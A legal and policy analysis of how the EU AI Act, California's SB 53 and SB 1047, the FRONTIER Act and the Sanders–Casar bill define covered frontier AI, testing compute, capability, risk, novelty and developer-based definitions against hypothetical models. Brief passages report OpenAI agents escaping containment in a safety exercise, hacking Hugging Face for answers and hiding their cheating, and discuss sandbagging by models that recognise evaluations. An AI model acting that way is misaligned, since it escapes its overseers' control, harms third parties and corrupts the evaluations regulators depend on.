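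The state has a better case when the simulator was itself built from recorded data. Güzel and colleagues trained a world model, a neural network that predicts what will happen after each action, on recordings that others had collected. They then trained an agent entirely on the world model's predictions, so everything it learned came indirectly from the recordings. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) uses a language model as the simulator. Agents that practised on its imitation of a search engine scored 50.3 percent on a later test, compared with 45.6 percent for agents that practised on a real one. Training in wholly invented worlds also carried over to real searches.

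Suppose a company trained a world model on most of the web and then trained an agent from scratch inside it. If SB 53 did not cover the agent, the company could escape the law by putting one extra neural network between the data and the product. A judge would probably not allow that. If the agent were instead trained in a hand-written simulator, there would be no earlier data set, and the state would have to rely on the agent's stored experience. The developer would probably win that case.

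The European Commission's guidelines avoid this argument but leave room for a similar one about compute. For the 10^25 threshold, the provider should count nearly all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, which seems to include running the simulator. But the guidelines exempt compute used to train "auxiliary" models, such as the reward models that score an agent's attempts, and a provider could argue that a world model is auxiliary too. If the world model took 8 × 10^25 FLOP to train and the agent took 5 × 10^24, the provider could then report a total below the threshold.

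### Does learning after release count as training?

In the EU, compute used to train a model after release probably counts towards the 10^25 FLOP threshold. The recital on cumulative compute refers to activities that enhance a model "prior to deployment", so the provider of a continual learner could argue that the count stops at release. However, the Commission says that providers should include any compute that directly updates the parameters and keep monitoring the total throughout the model's life. On that approach, the continual learner passes the threshold five weeks after release.

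The Act's definition covers a model that "displays" generality and "is capable" of many tasks. A system that has learned very little when it goes on sale meets neither condition, and its provider could argue that it is selling an ability to learn. That argument would work at first, but the Commission treats a model as the same model for its whole life, so the definition should apply once the system has become general.

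Under SB 53, the compute total includes later training that "the developer applies" to an earlier foundation model. If the continual learner runs on the developer's own servers, the developer is plausibly applying reinforcement learning every day, and the total passes 10^26 operations after 95 weeks. SB 53 may cover the developer from the start, because it includes anyone who has begun training a frontier model and "intends to use" enough compute. If each customer has a separate copy that learns on the customer's own machines, it is hard to say that the developer applies the training. If 1,000 copies split the same weekly total equally, each would take about 1,800 years to reach 10^26 operations.

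Oak Lab's goal is more extreme. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain. Nvidia's H100, a current AI chip, can perform up to about 10^15 operations per second on 700 watts. At the same efficiency, a 20-watt learner would perform about 9 × 10^20 operations in a year and would need more than a century to reach even the EU's lowest threshold, 10^23 FLOP. If the plan worked, no compute threshold in these laws could cover the resulting AI.

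### Is a team of narrow models one model?

EU law treats a model as a component of a system, so 40 specialists linked by ordinary software look like 40 models in one system. Each specialist used more than 10^23 FLOP, and some generate text, but the Commission's examples exclude models that can do only one thing. The Commission says it understands "model" broadly, but it means that successive versions of a model count as one model, not that separate models do.

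Under the Commission's rule on merging, the compute count depends on how a provider combines models, even though a customer might notice no difference. A provider that blends the weights of several models into one network has to add up the compute that went into all of them, but not if it keeps them separate and connects them with software.

American wording makes it easier to argue that the team is covered. In the text on Counsel Stack, SB 53 defines an artificial intelligence model as "an engineered or machine-based system" that produces outputs from inputs. The team fits that description. A state could argue that the team is a single model designed for general output, that its combined training data is broad, and that its training took 2 × 10^26 operations in total. The same argument could be made under the FRONTIER Act, which borrows a federal definition that also starts from a machine-based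 system.

The developer could reply that SB 53 refers to "the original training run", in the singular, and that the team never had one. The law also excludes some harms that a frontier model causes "in combination with other software", which suggests that the model is separate from the software around it. These points make the developer's reading more natural, but the state's is reasonable. Executive Order 14110, by contrast, defined an AI model as a component of an information system, which is close to the European position.

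### Does a general robot fail the output test?

The robot model is the clearest case in which the EU's law and guidance lead to different results. Its developer trained it by self-supervision on a large amount of data, and with that much compute it certainly has more than a billion parameters. Under Recital 98, such a model should be considered general. If it can cook, clean, weld and pack boxes, it also performs a wide range of distinct tasks in the ordinary sense.

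The guidelines' criterion nevertheless excludes it, because it generates neither language nor images or video from text. A model that predicts the next frames of a video from earlier frames would also fail the test. The Commission justifies the output condition by arguing that language gives a model an unmatched range of abilities. This is a fair description of the models on the market in 2025, but it is little evidence of how much a robot could do without language.

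The robot's provider could not safely rely on the criterion, because the guidelines allow exceptions and a court would give the Act and its recitals more weight. But it would have no reason to come forward, and a company whose robot model started as a language model would have an incentive to remove the model's ability to write. The model would then fall outside the criterion but keep most of what it had learned.

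In the United States, the same model would probably meet SB 53's data condition, since video of many activities is a broad dataset even if it is all one kind of data. The remaining doubt is whether motor commands count as general output, and the law's wording would slightly favour the state if it argued that they do.

### The frugal learner in numbers

Suppose a company trains a language model with 20 billion parameters on 8.3 trillion tokens. The usual approximation gives 6 × (2 × 10^10) × (8.3 × 10^12) ≈ 10^24 FLOP. With 1,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, the run takes 29 days. At $2 per chip-hour, it costs about $1.4 million. The model is as good as the best model on the market, whose developers used more than 10^26 FLOP.

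This total is ten times the EU's 10^23 threshold. The model also generates text and is plainly general, so it is a general-purpose AI model and the company must meet the Act's basic duties.

The 10^25 threshold for systemic risk is ten times the total, so the Act does not presume that the model has high-impact capabilities. The model does have them, because it matches the most advanced models, and the Commission says that this is enough to put a model in the second tier. But according to a footnote in the guidelines, only the compute threshold and certain large modifications of existing models currently trigger the duty to notify the Commission. So the company can owe all the heavier duties without having to tell anyone. The Commission would find out only if it noticed the model's test results or its scientific panel alerted it.

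In the United States, the model meets all three conditions for a foundation model but is not a frontier model under SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act, because its total training compute is a hundredth of the 10^26 threshold and neither text has another way to qualify.

Legislators could cover it by moving the threshold below 10^24. Judging by Epoch AI's counts of models above 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP, a threshold between the two would have covered at least dozens of models in mid-2025, most of them far from the frontier. A lower threshold might still not bring the company under the main duties. SB 53 limits most of these to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The FRONTIER Act, in the version the U.S. House of Representatives received in July, would limit them to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. A company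 that can train a leading model for $1.4 million may never spend that much.

### Failures of category and failures of threshold

The frugal learner and the simulation-trained agent fall outside American law for different reasons. The frugal learner fails only SB 53's compute threshold, so the law would cover it if the threshold were zero. Even a threshold of zero would not bring in the simulation-trained agent if a simulator does not count as a data set, because the agent would still be outside the category of model the law covers.

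By this test, the robot model has a category problem under the EU guidelines, because lowering the 10^23 threshold would not change the kind of output it produces. The team also has a category problem, under Article 3(63), because a narrow specialist stays narrow at any level of compute. The continual learner mostly has a threshold problem, but legislators could reduce it without lowering the number by saying clearly that learning after release counts toward the threshold and who has to count it.

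Lowering a threshold to cover one model always brings in weaker models too. Fixing a category failure need not involve that trade-off, because drafters can change or remove the word that causes it. But category failures are harder to notice, since people can debate whether the threshold should be 10^25 or 10^26 without realizing that the definition excludes some models at either number. The power to amend a definition may also cover one kind of failure and not the other. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the regulator could only raise the compute threshold.

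### Caputo's "pretraining frontier"

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) argued that nearly every major frontier AI rule relied on the assumption that developers make models more capable by scaling up pretraining. While that was true, regulators had an easy job. Large training runs needed scarce chips, which officials could track. Officials could also use scaling laws to roughly forecast what the next model would be able to do, and only a few rich companies could afford to build it.

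Caputo used the term "pretraining frontier" for the highest capability that developers could reach by scaling pretraining alone. In early 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were reportedly disappointed with their latest large pretraining runs, and some researchers blamed a shortage of good training data. If the companies had reached that limit, Caputo reasoned, others would catch up. Demand for training chips would fall, researchers would leave to start their own laboratories, and venture capitalists would fund many different attempts to get past the limit. Regulators would have more companies to watch, and compute triggers would miss the new methods.

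These predictions were conditional. Caputo also described futures in which existing rules would keep working because progress stalled or pretraining recovered, and another in which companies found something else to scale.

The prediction about researchers has come true. Kahn lists a group of "neolabs", many of them started by people from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, including Thinking Machines Lab, Safe Superintelligence and Ineffable. Venture capital has funded much of this. It is weak evidence for Caputo's mechanism, though, because some of these companies are older than the paper. Starting a laboratory also does not mean reaching the frontier, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google still have the strongest public models.

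The prediction about chips looks wrong so far, since even a company that rejects the language model approach wants a lot of computing power. Adshead (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*, reports that Ineffable has arranged to use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips to train what it calls "superlearners". Training such an agent could well take more than 10^26 operations, and its developer could still argue that it never had a data set. Capabilities have not plateaued either. Today's leading models are far stronger than those of early 2025, partly because developers now scale reinforcement learning as well.

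Caputo's worry about compute triggers was partly justified, and legislators and officials have since dealt with some of it. Caputo doubted that the AI Act's phrase about cumulative training compute could cover reasoning models without being stretched "quite far". A few months later, the Commission adopted a broad reading that includes synthetic data and later training, and SB 53 names reinforcement learning explicitly. Compute that a model uses while answering questions still doesn't count. Executive Order 14110 also had a trigger for data centres with a theoretical capacity above 10^20 operations per second, but it would not have caught a frugal learner. A data centre of that size could in theory finish the frugal learner's whole training run in under three hours, so the developer would never need one.

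Caputo writes mostly about thresholds and discusses the category of technology regulated only once, warning that the AI Act's choice of "models" could prove a weakness if systems and agents become the main source of risk. The shift from pretraining to reinforcement learning has mostly moved compute from one stage of training to another, which a better counting rule can handle, and has not yet produced a leading model trained without a data set.

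### How much the gaps matter now

The strongest systems at the end of 2026 still start with pretraining. Training in simulated worlds has become important, but mainly as a later stage. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for improving a language model, includes training on about 10,000 tasks in 1,000 synthetic environments, which raised scores on two tests of tool use by 7.8 and 9.8 percentage points. The model could already read and follow instructions before this training. Google DeepMind likewise built SIMA 2 on Gemini, its general language model, and then trained it in simulated worlds. The definitions apply easily to both systems.

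Courts can also interpret a definition by its purpose. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) sets out the usual methods for interpreting EU law, which consider the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding provisions and the aim of the rule. It adds the principle of *effet utile*, under which judges should prefer a reading that gives a provision practical effect. American judges give purpose less weight when the text is clear, but "data set" and "generality of output" are open enough for them to consider it. Interpreting by purpose helps much more with failures of category than with failures of threshold, because a judge can decide that stored experience is a data set but cannot read 10^26 as 10^24.

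A legislature might reasonably decline to write rules for machines that may never exist. Sutton does not claim to know how to build OaK yet, and nobody has shown that an agent trained only in simulation can become as general as a language model. Extra clauses for hypothetical machines would give lawyers more to argue about and might still describe the wrong ones. This is a good reason not to add "or a simulator" to a statute, but a weaker reason to keep the data set condition. The placeholder in the executive order left that condition out, so it covered the simulation-trained agent without anyone having to predict it, though it also covered the occasional very large weather model.

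The value of acting early also depends on how much warning legislators would get. Ineffable became a company in November 2025, raised $1.1 billion the following April and had a deal for advanced chips by June. After the court ruling, EU negotiators took more than seven years to agree on how to treat gene-edited plants. If reinforcement learning in simulation works as well as Silver hopes, a legislature that waits for proof could easily take longer to amend its definition than Ineffable takes to train its first frontier agent.

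## Defining covered AI by what it can do

A capable model trained with relatively few operations falls outside American law because SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act count the operations used in training and do not test what the finished model can do. A capability definition would cover any model that reached a certain level of ability, whether its developer used web text, a simulator or an unusually efficient algorithm. Applying that definition requires measuring ability, and most of the standard tests assume a model that reads and writes, so the definition may be less technology-neutral than it sounds.

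### Three ways to set the level

A legislature can set the capability threshold in absolute terms, for instance by covering any model that can break into well-defended software without human help. It can set the threshold relative to the best current models, as the EU does with "high-impact capabilities". Or it can name a date and cover every model at least as capable as the leading models were on that date.

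To see how these tests would apply as AI improves, suppose everyone agreed on a scale of ability with no upper limit. The best model scores 50 in 2024, and the top score rises by 20 points every two years. A cheap model that anyone can download matches each top score two years later. The absolute test covers models that score at least 60, the relative test covers models within 10 points of the best, and the dated test covers models at least as good as the best model of 2024.

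| Year | Best model | Cheap model | Absolute test (60) | Relative test | Dated test (50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 50 | 30 | Covers neither | Covers the best (40 or more) | Covers the best |
| 2026 | 70 | 50 | Covers the best | Covers the best (60 or more) | Covers both |
| 2028 | 90 | 70 | Covers both | Covers the best (80 or more) | Covers both |

The absolute and dated tests both set a fixed level, so they cover more models every year, much as the MTOPS limit came to cover desktop computers. But a dated test lets legislators start at the current frontier without deciding which abilities matter.

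A relative test keeps the group of covered models small by dropping older ones. In 2028 it no longer covers a model that scores 70, which was the world's best score two years earlier. That may be reasonable for hacking, if defenders have spent those two years using better AI to fix the flaws that such a model can find. It is harder to justify for biological weapons, because people's immune systems don't improve much in two years.

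A relative test must also specify how far a model can fall behind the leader and still count. In May 2026 Sexton listed seven models as frontier, each from a different company. The EU's wording is stricter, since a model must "match or exceed" the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. Taken literally, that could exclude the second-best model in the world, and a provider could try to leave the tier whenever a rival released a better one. The presumption at 10^25 FLOP reduces this problem in practice, because the provider has to supply the evidence that its model falls short.

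### The SB 1047 equivalence clause

The version of SB 1047 that the California Senate passed in May 2024 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered any model trained with enough computing power that it "could reasonably be expected to have similar or greater performance" as one trained with 10^26 operations "in 2024", judged by the benchmarks in common use. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, the drafters added this second criterion to future-proof the bill against more efficient training.

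The clause would have been awkward to apply. By the end of 2024, no company had released a model trained with 10^26 operations. Grok 3 was the first to pass that mark, in February 2025, according to Maldonado in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. Developers would therefore have had to compare their planned models with a hypothetical one, whose scores they could only estimate from those of smaller models. The reference to common benchmarks was also ambiguous. If it meant the benchmarks of 2024, good models would soon get nearly full marks on many of them. If it meant the benchmarks in common use when the developer applied the law, there might be no scores for 2024 models.

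Opponents argued that the bill would stifle innovation, and the State Assembly amended it repeatedly. The final version replaced the clause with a cost floor, though not because of these difficulties. The enrolled text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered models that took both more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. The developer would calculate the cost from average cloud prices at the start of training.

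After the change, the safeguard could only remove models from coverage, because the cost floor was an extra condition on top of the compute threshold. The equivalence clause had been an alternative to the threshold, so it could only add models. At first the floor would have removed almost none. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours and cost $139 million. But if the price fell to $1, the same run would cost $69 million and the model would fall outside the bill. A developer would then need 1.44 × 10^26 operations to reach the floor, and twice that if the price halved again.

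Under the equivalence clause, the effective threshold would have fallen instead. If better algorithms halve the compute needed every nine months, as assumed earlier, a developer could match a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations by using 6.25 × 10^24 operations in 2027.

In the first section's example, company A trained a very capable model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and company B wasted 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP on a weak one. The May text would have covered both models. The final text would have covered neither company A's model nor company B's, whose training run costs about $83 million at $1 per chip-hour. Legislators had responded to a complaint about models like company B's with a change that also excluded models like company A's.

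Under the final bill, a state agency could have changed the compute threshold starting in 2027. The cost floor would have been adjusted for inflation each year, but any other change would have required a new statute. New York's later RAISE Act originally covered distilled models and had its own $100 million cost floor. Maldonado notes that the March 2026 amendments removed both provisions.

### The precursor traits in the Sanders–Casar bill

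The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, contains the most ambitious capability definition now before Congress. The bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, with prison terms of up to 20 years for some violations. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

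The sponsors changed the central definition before introducing the bill. In their earlier summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar proposed to cover systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. A prosecutor could plausibly have argued that today's leading models already do that. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill as introduced requires a system to beat human performance in most domains or tasks. That is a higher bar, though "most" depends on how one counts tasks. The EU's definition of a general-purpose model has the same difficulty. Both versions also cover a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

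A further part of the bill makes the higher bar matter less. It prohibits anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays any one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describe traits that include the ability to:

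- automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development
- get around restrictions to hack into computers
- "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive humans
- modify its own functions.

Reason objects that the list would outlaw AI that companies already use. Its main evidence is the sponsors' press release, which said that current models can hack into computers and can "automate research to build smarter AI". A press release is not a legal finding, but other sources also report these capabilities. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* cites a report by Anthropic that in August 2026 AI systems completed 26 percent of the company's internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 percent five months earlier. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes how more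 than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment, and tried to hide their cheating.

The objection therefore seems right about the bill's reach. The sponsors might not mind that, as they also want to pause work on systems trained with 10^25 operations or more until a new federal department has set rules. But Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, and it sets no minimum level for the traits. A program that bluffs at poker deceives humans. A weak model gives a novice some uplift compared with no help, and perhaps none compared with a good library. Software that adjusts itself to its user arguably modifies its own functions, and a continual learner does so by design. An absolute test needs to specify how much of a capability counts, such as how much uplift, for whom and compared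 with what.

### The case for a dynamic capability definition

Maldonado, writing for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, proposes that Congress direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, to develop a "dynamic definition" in consultation with the private sector. The definition would be based on capabilities relevant to the risks that frontier laws address, and CAISI would have a process for updating it.

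The argument for defining covered AI by capability starts from the weakness of the 10^26 threshold. Maldonado says that it has no strong technical basis and that the Biden administration chose it when no model on the market had crossed it. Epoch AI projects that about 30 notable models will exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. But developers can stay below the threshold by deriving small, capable models from large ones through distillation or pruning (removing parameters that contribute little). Developers of two models with identical abilities can then have different duties. Sexton reaches a similar conclusion and would let officials, in coordination with CAISI, designate models by capability.

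The criticism of the number is persuasive, but Maldonado wants the category both to cover dangerous capabilities and to stay limited to a relatively small number of models, and these aims can conflict. If 200 models in 2030 can each help a novice make a pathogen, a definition based on the danger has to cover all 200. Keeping the category small would mean excluding most of them even though they can still help a novice make a pathogen. CAISI would have to choose between an absolute and a relative test. Congress should probably make that choice itself, because it determines whether the law covers dangerous models or leading ones.

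### Test scores as legal evidence

Applying any of these definitions requires evidence of what a model can do, usually a benchmark score, but a benchmark can stop being useful within a few years. In 2020 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and OpenAI's GPT-3 answered about 44 percent correctly. GPT-4 reached about 86 percent in 2023. By 2024 the best models from several companies scored within a few points of each other, so the test was saturated and no longer separated them.

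Suppose a legislature had written in 2020 that its law would cover any model scoring above 80 percent on MMLU. No model would have met that threshold at first, but GPT-4 would have qualified less than three years later. An absolute test like this can still be applied after the benchmark saturates, because a model that scores 90 percent has clearly passed 80 percent. But cheaper models will follow, and the law will cover them too. A relative test is harder to apply, because once several models score close to 100 percent, the small differences between them are mostly noise and don't show which models are the most advanced. The regulator then needs a harder benchmark, and providers can argue about whether it measures the same thing.

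How evaluators score a test can also decide who has to comply. Suppose a model answers 95 percent of a benchmark's questions correctly on a single try, but only 85 percent correctly on every one of several tries. A law with a 90 percent threshold would cover the model under the first scoring method but not the second.

For misuse, the chance of succeeding at least once in many attempts usually matters more than the success rate per attempt. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 5 percent of attempts, someone who tries 50 times has a 92 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95^50), assuming the attempts are independent. The attacker must also recognise the success, which is easy when breaking into a server and much harder when designing a virus. Consistency matters more when the concern is an agent that runs a power grid and occasionally makes a serious mistake. If a statute uses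 only the phrase "capable of", evaluators have to guess which measure the legislature meant.

A low score is weaker evidence of a model's ability than a high one. A model cannot easily get 97 percent by accident, but it may get 40 percent because the evaluators wrote poor prompts, withheld useful tools or allowed too little computation. Companies normally want high scores for advertising, but a legal threshold gives them a reason to want low ones, at least in the tests they show to regulators.

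The model's behaviour adds to the uncertainty. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reported more signs that the model could recognise when it was being evaluated, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026). A model that can recognise a test could in principle perform below its real level, which researchers call sandbagging, though this finding does not show that Astra hid any ability. Volkswagen's cars also recognised the official test, but engineers had written the software to cheat, and prosecutors could find them. If a model learned during training to underperform on tests, the developer might not know, and it would be hard to say that anyone had broken the law.

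Evaluators can reduce the problem by fine-tuning the model on the tested task before they measure it, which makes poor performance harder to sustain. Executive Order 14110 gave a legal basis for this because it covered models that "could be easily modified to exhibit" dangerous abilities. SB 53's definition has no such wording, and a purely score-based test would need something like it.

### Applying a capability test before the model exists

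Even a perfect test would come too late to help a developer plan a training run, and a law that relied on it could not require precautions during training. This is a problem if a model might escape during development, but less so for duties that begin at release, such as publishing a risk assessment, because the developer will have test results by then.

One option is to define the capability broadly and let experts judge each case. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* suggests using general wording in the statute and putting specific benchmarks in regulations, which an agency can change more easily. The European Commission's power to designate models under Annex XIII works roughly this way. Experts can consider several tests together, discount a saturated one and notice signs of sandbagging. But their judgments are harder to predict, and how much that matters depends on the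 penalty. In *Hoffman Estates*, a case about drug paraphernalia, the Supreme Court said that it tolerates more vagueness in civil laws than in criminal ones. A broad capability standard is therefore easier to defend against a vagueness challenge if it can require a company to publish a safety plan than if it can expose the company's engineers to prison.

Developers could also forecast capability before training, as the SB 1047 clause required, and they already do some of this for their own planning. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final prediction error from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, and its success rate on a set of programming problems from runs that used at most a thousandth. Such forecasts work best for average performance on familiar tasks and are less reliable for abilities that appear suddenly, which worry legislators most.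 The forecasts also depend on experience with one way of building AI. The developer of a simulation-trained agent would have no long record of similar models to extrapolate from, so it could honestly say it did not know what to expect.

The most practical reply is to use compute as a first filter and capability as the legal test. The final text of SB 1047 came close to this. The bill used compute and cost to define which models it covered, but before releasing one, the developer had to assess whether it was "reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm", such as a cyberattack on infrastructure causing $500 million in damage. Developers could use the compute figure to plan ahead, and the assessment would keep a large but harmless model from facing the same restrictions as a dangerous one.

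This kind of filter still misses a model that becomes highly capable with little training compute, because the model is never assessed. Legislators could avoid that by covering a developer if it plans a large enough training run or if its own tests later show that the model has passed the capability threshold. The second condition would depend on honest reporting, but a company that sells a leading model trained with little compute will probably advertise its scores, which would make it hard to tell a regulator that the model is weak. A company that keeps the model for internal use would not face this pressure to report honestly.

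### Which test cases a capability definition would catch

The answers depend on whether a definition relies on standard written benchmarks or describes abilities broadly, for example as matching the most advanced AI across a wide range of tasks.

| Test case | Written benchmarks | Broad description |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation-trained agent | No, if it cannot read the questions | Yes, if evaluators can test it on suitable tasks |
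| Continual learner | Not at release, but later if someone repeats the test | Not at release, but later |
| Frugal learner | Yes | Yes |
| Team of specialists | Only if evaluators test the whole team | Only if the law applies to the whole team |
| Video-trained robot model | No, if it cannot read the questions | Yes, if physical tasks count |

A capability test clearly covers the frugal learner, which is by definition as capable as the best models. The equivalence clause in SB 1047 would probably have covered it too, but that clause depended on what the developer could reasonably expect before training. A developer surprised by the result could have argued that the model was not covered.

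The continual learner needs repeated tests. Its customers' copies may also learn different things, so that only some cross the threshold. Whether the team of specialists is covered depends on whether the law applies to systems as well as models. The Sanders–Casar definition refers to an AI system, which makes the team easier to include than the word "model" would.

The simulation-trained agent and the robot model show that a capability definition can still be architecture-specific. The May 2024 clause in SB 1047 relied on benchmarks for "state-of-the-art foundation models", which in practice were mostly written questions. An agent that cannot read would score zero on them even if it could run a factory. Broad wording avoids this problem, but a relative test then has to rank abilities with no common scale. It is unclear whether a robot that can cook, weld and repair engines matches a language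 model that proves theorems. The Sanders–Casar bill compares AI with human "cognitive" performance, so a court might decide that much of the robot's work does not count.

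## Defining covered AI by risk, novelty or developer

A capability test measures what a model can do, but legislators worry more about deaths, sabotage and unpleasant surprises, and a very capable model need not cause any of them. A law could instead cover AI because it is dangerous, because regulators don't yet understand it, or because of the company that builds it. These approaches need not mention data sets or FLOP, although most actual drafts do.

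### Risk

Executive Order 14110 came closest to defining covered AI by risk, since one of its conditions concerned performance at "tasks that pose a serious risk to security". *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes this as a capability threshold combined with a risk threshold, and notes that such wording can specify the type of risk without addressing its severity.

The best argument for defining covered AI by risk is that the definition can leave out highly capable but harmless models. A model that translated 200 languages better than any human might do very well on a general capability test without helping anybody build a weapon. A pure risk test could also cover a narrow tool that the order's other conditions would have excluded, such as MegaSyn, the drug-design program that generated toxic molecules.

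Risk is harder to measure than capability because it also depends on what people do. Suppose trials show that a model raises an amateur's chance of making a working pathogen from 1 percent to 3 percent per attempt. To turn that into a risk, a regulator has to estimate how often people will try, which can't be learned by testing the model. If one person tries every 20 years, the model adds 0.001 expected successes a year. If five people try every year, it adds 0.1, a hundred times as many.

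Risk can also change while the model stays the same. It rises when a company releases the weights of a model that it previously kept behind a guarded service, and it may fall when a new vaccine arrives. A strict risk definition would therefore cover the same model at some times and not others, and its developer could argue that good safeguards had taken it outside the law. The executive order prevented that argument by covering models regardless of their safeguards, but this removed much of the difference between a risk definition and a capability definition.

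*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) raises a further objection. If a law applies only to models with dangerous properties, developers have a reason not to look for those properties, and the public relies on developers for most of what it knows about such properties. A frontier AI law is also partly meant to help find out which dangers are real, so its coverage can't depend on already knowing. Ball and Ramakrishnan would still consider a trigger for models that clearly show certain highly dangerous capabilities, if legislators drafted it cautiously.

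### Catastrophic risk in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act use risk to set developers' duties and leave it out of the definition of a covered model. Both define "catastrophic risk" by reference to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. In the FRONTIER Act, the harm must come from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of the following:

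- helps someone develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Large developers must publish a framework for assessing and reducing these risks. Under the FRONTIER Act, outside reviewers must also judge whether the very largest developers have reduced the risks enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh them. These estimates are just as uncertain as they would be in a definition, but a developer that gets one wrong still knows the law applies to it.

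The drawback is that both laws define catastrophic risk as a risk from a frontier model. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or use of a frontier model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary could not use this power on an agent that was about to escape its developer's control if the agent fell outside the definition of a foundation model.

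The bill's compute threshold is circular in the same way. The regulator must set it so that the law covers models and developers "whose activities present catastrophic risk", but under the bill's definition, a model below the threshold cannot present a catastrophic risk, however dangerous it is. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) calls the framework "risk-based", which describes the bill's duties better than its coverage.

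### Novelty

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* also discusses an "epistemic element", which would cover models that regulators do not yet understand well. One of the main reasons for regulating frontier models separately is that nobody can reliably predict their capabilities. This approach is attractive because it makes an unfamiliar way of building AI a reason for coverage, whereas under SB 53 it can leave a model uncovered.

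The model for this proposal is the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, under which a chemical is new if it is not on an official list called the Inventory. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) compiled the first version in 1977, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *The Toxic Substances Control Act Frequently Asked Questions*, a law firm's guide. A new chemical joins the list as follows:

1. A company notifies the EPA at least 90 days before it starts making the chemical.
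2. The EPA reviews the notice and reaches one of five possible conclusions about the likelihood of unreasonable risk, as a rule in the Federal Register (2024) explains. It may impose restrictions.
3. The company starts production and tells the EPA, which adds the chemical to the Inventory.

If the agency misses its deadline, the company is normally entitled to a refund of its fees under EPA guidance, but it still has to wait for the conclusion before starting production. A listed chemical can also come back for review if the agency has issued a "significant new use rule" for it and somebody plans a use that the rule covers. The EPA proposed another batch of these rules in November 2025.

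A frontier AI law could work similarly. A developer would notify a regulator about an unfamiliar model, and the model would leave the category once the regulator had studied it and understood its capabilities and risks. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Arnold and Bernardo, 2025), a set of comments on a report for California's governor, discusses how a law might release models from its requirements. The developer could certify that its model qualifies, or the law could require an outside certifier or a regulator to decide. One of the paper's examples is a model that has not materially contributed to a particular risk after months of use.

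Self-certification would make little sense in a law based on novelty, because the developer usually understands its model before the regulator does. A decision by the regulator would be more credible but slower. Companies now release new models every few months, so even a 90-day review like the EPA's could take up much of a model's commercial life.

Regulators would also find it harder to tell whether a model is new than whether a chemical is. Two samples with the same molecular structure are the same substance, but a developer can slightly change every weight in a model by fine-tuning it for an afternoon, so the regulator would need a test of similarity. Van Arsdale and Frazier (2023), in *Defining “Frontier AI”*, point to generic drugs, which get a less rigorous review if the manufacturer shows that they are similar enough to an approved drug. A regulator could compare models by training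 method, size and test results, but a small change can matter a great deal. For example, brief fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards while leaving most of its other behaviour intact.

A definition based on novelty alone would cover far too many models, because university researchers constantly build unfamiliar ones, and nearly all of them are weak. The chemicals law exempts small quantities made for research. An AI law would need a similar exemption, probably for models below a certain level of compute or capability, which would bring back the problems of those thresholds.

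A novelty-based definition handles dangerous models poorly once regulators understand them well. If a year of testing proved that a model reliably helps novices make nerve agents, the model would no longer be unfamiliar, so it would leave the category just when the evidence of its danger was strongest. The law would need separate rules for known dangers, as the chemicals law has for substances already on the Inventory. A list can also be a poor record of what regulators know. The first Inventory contained about 62,000 chemicals already on the market, most of which the EPA had never reviewed for safety.

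### The case for regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan want coverage to depend on the company. Their sample text would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one.

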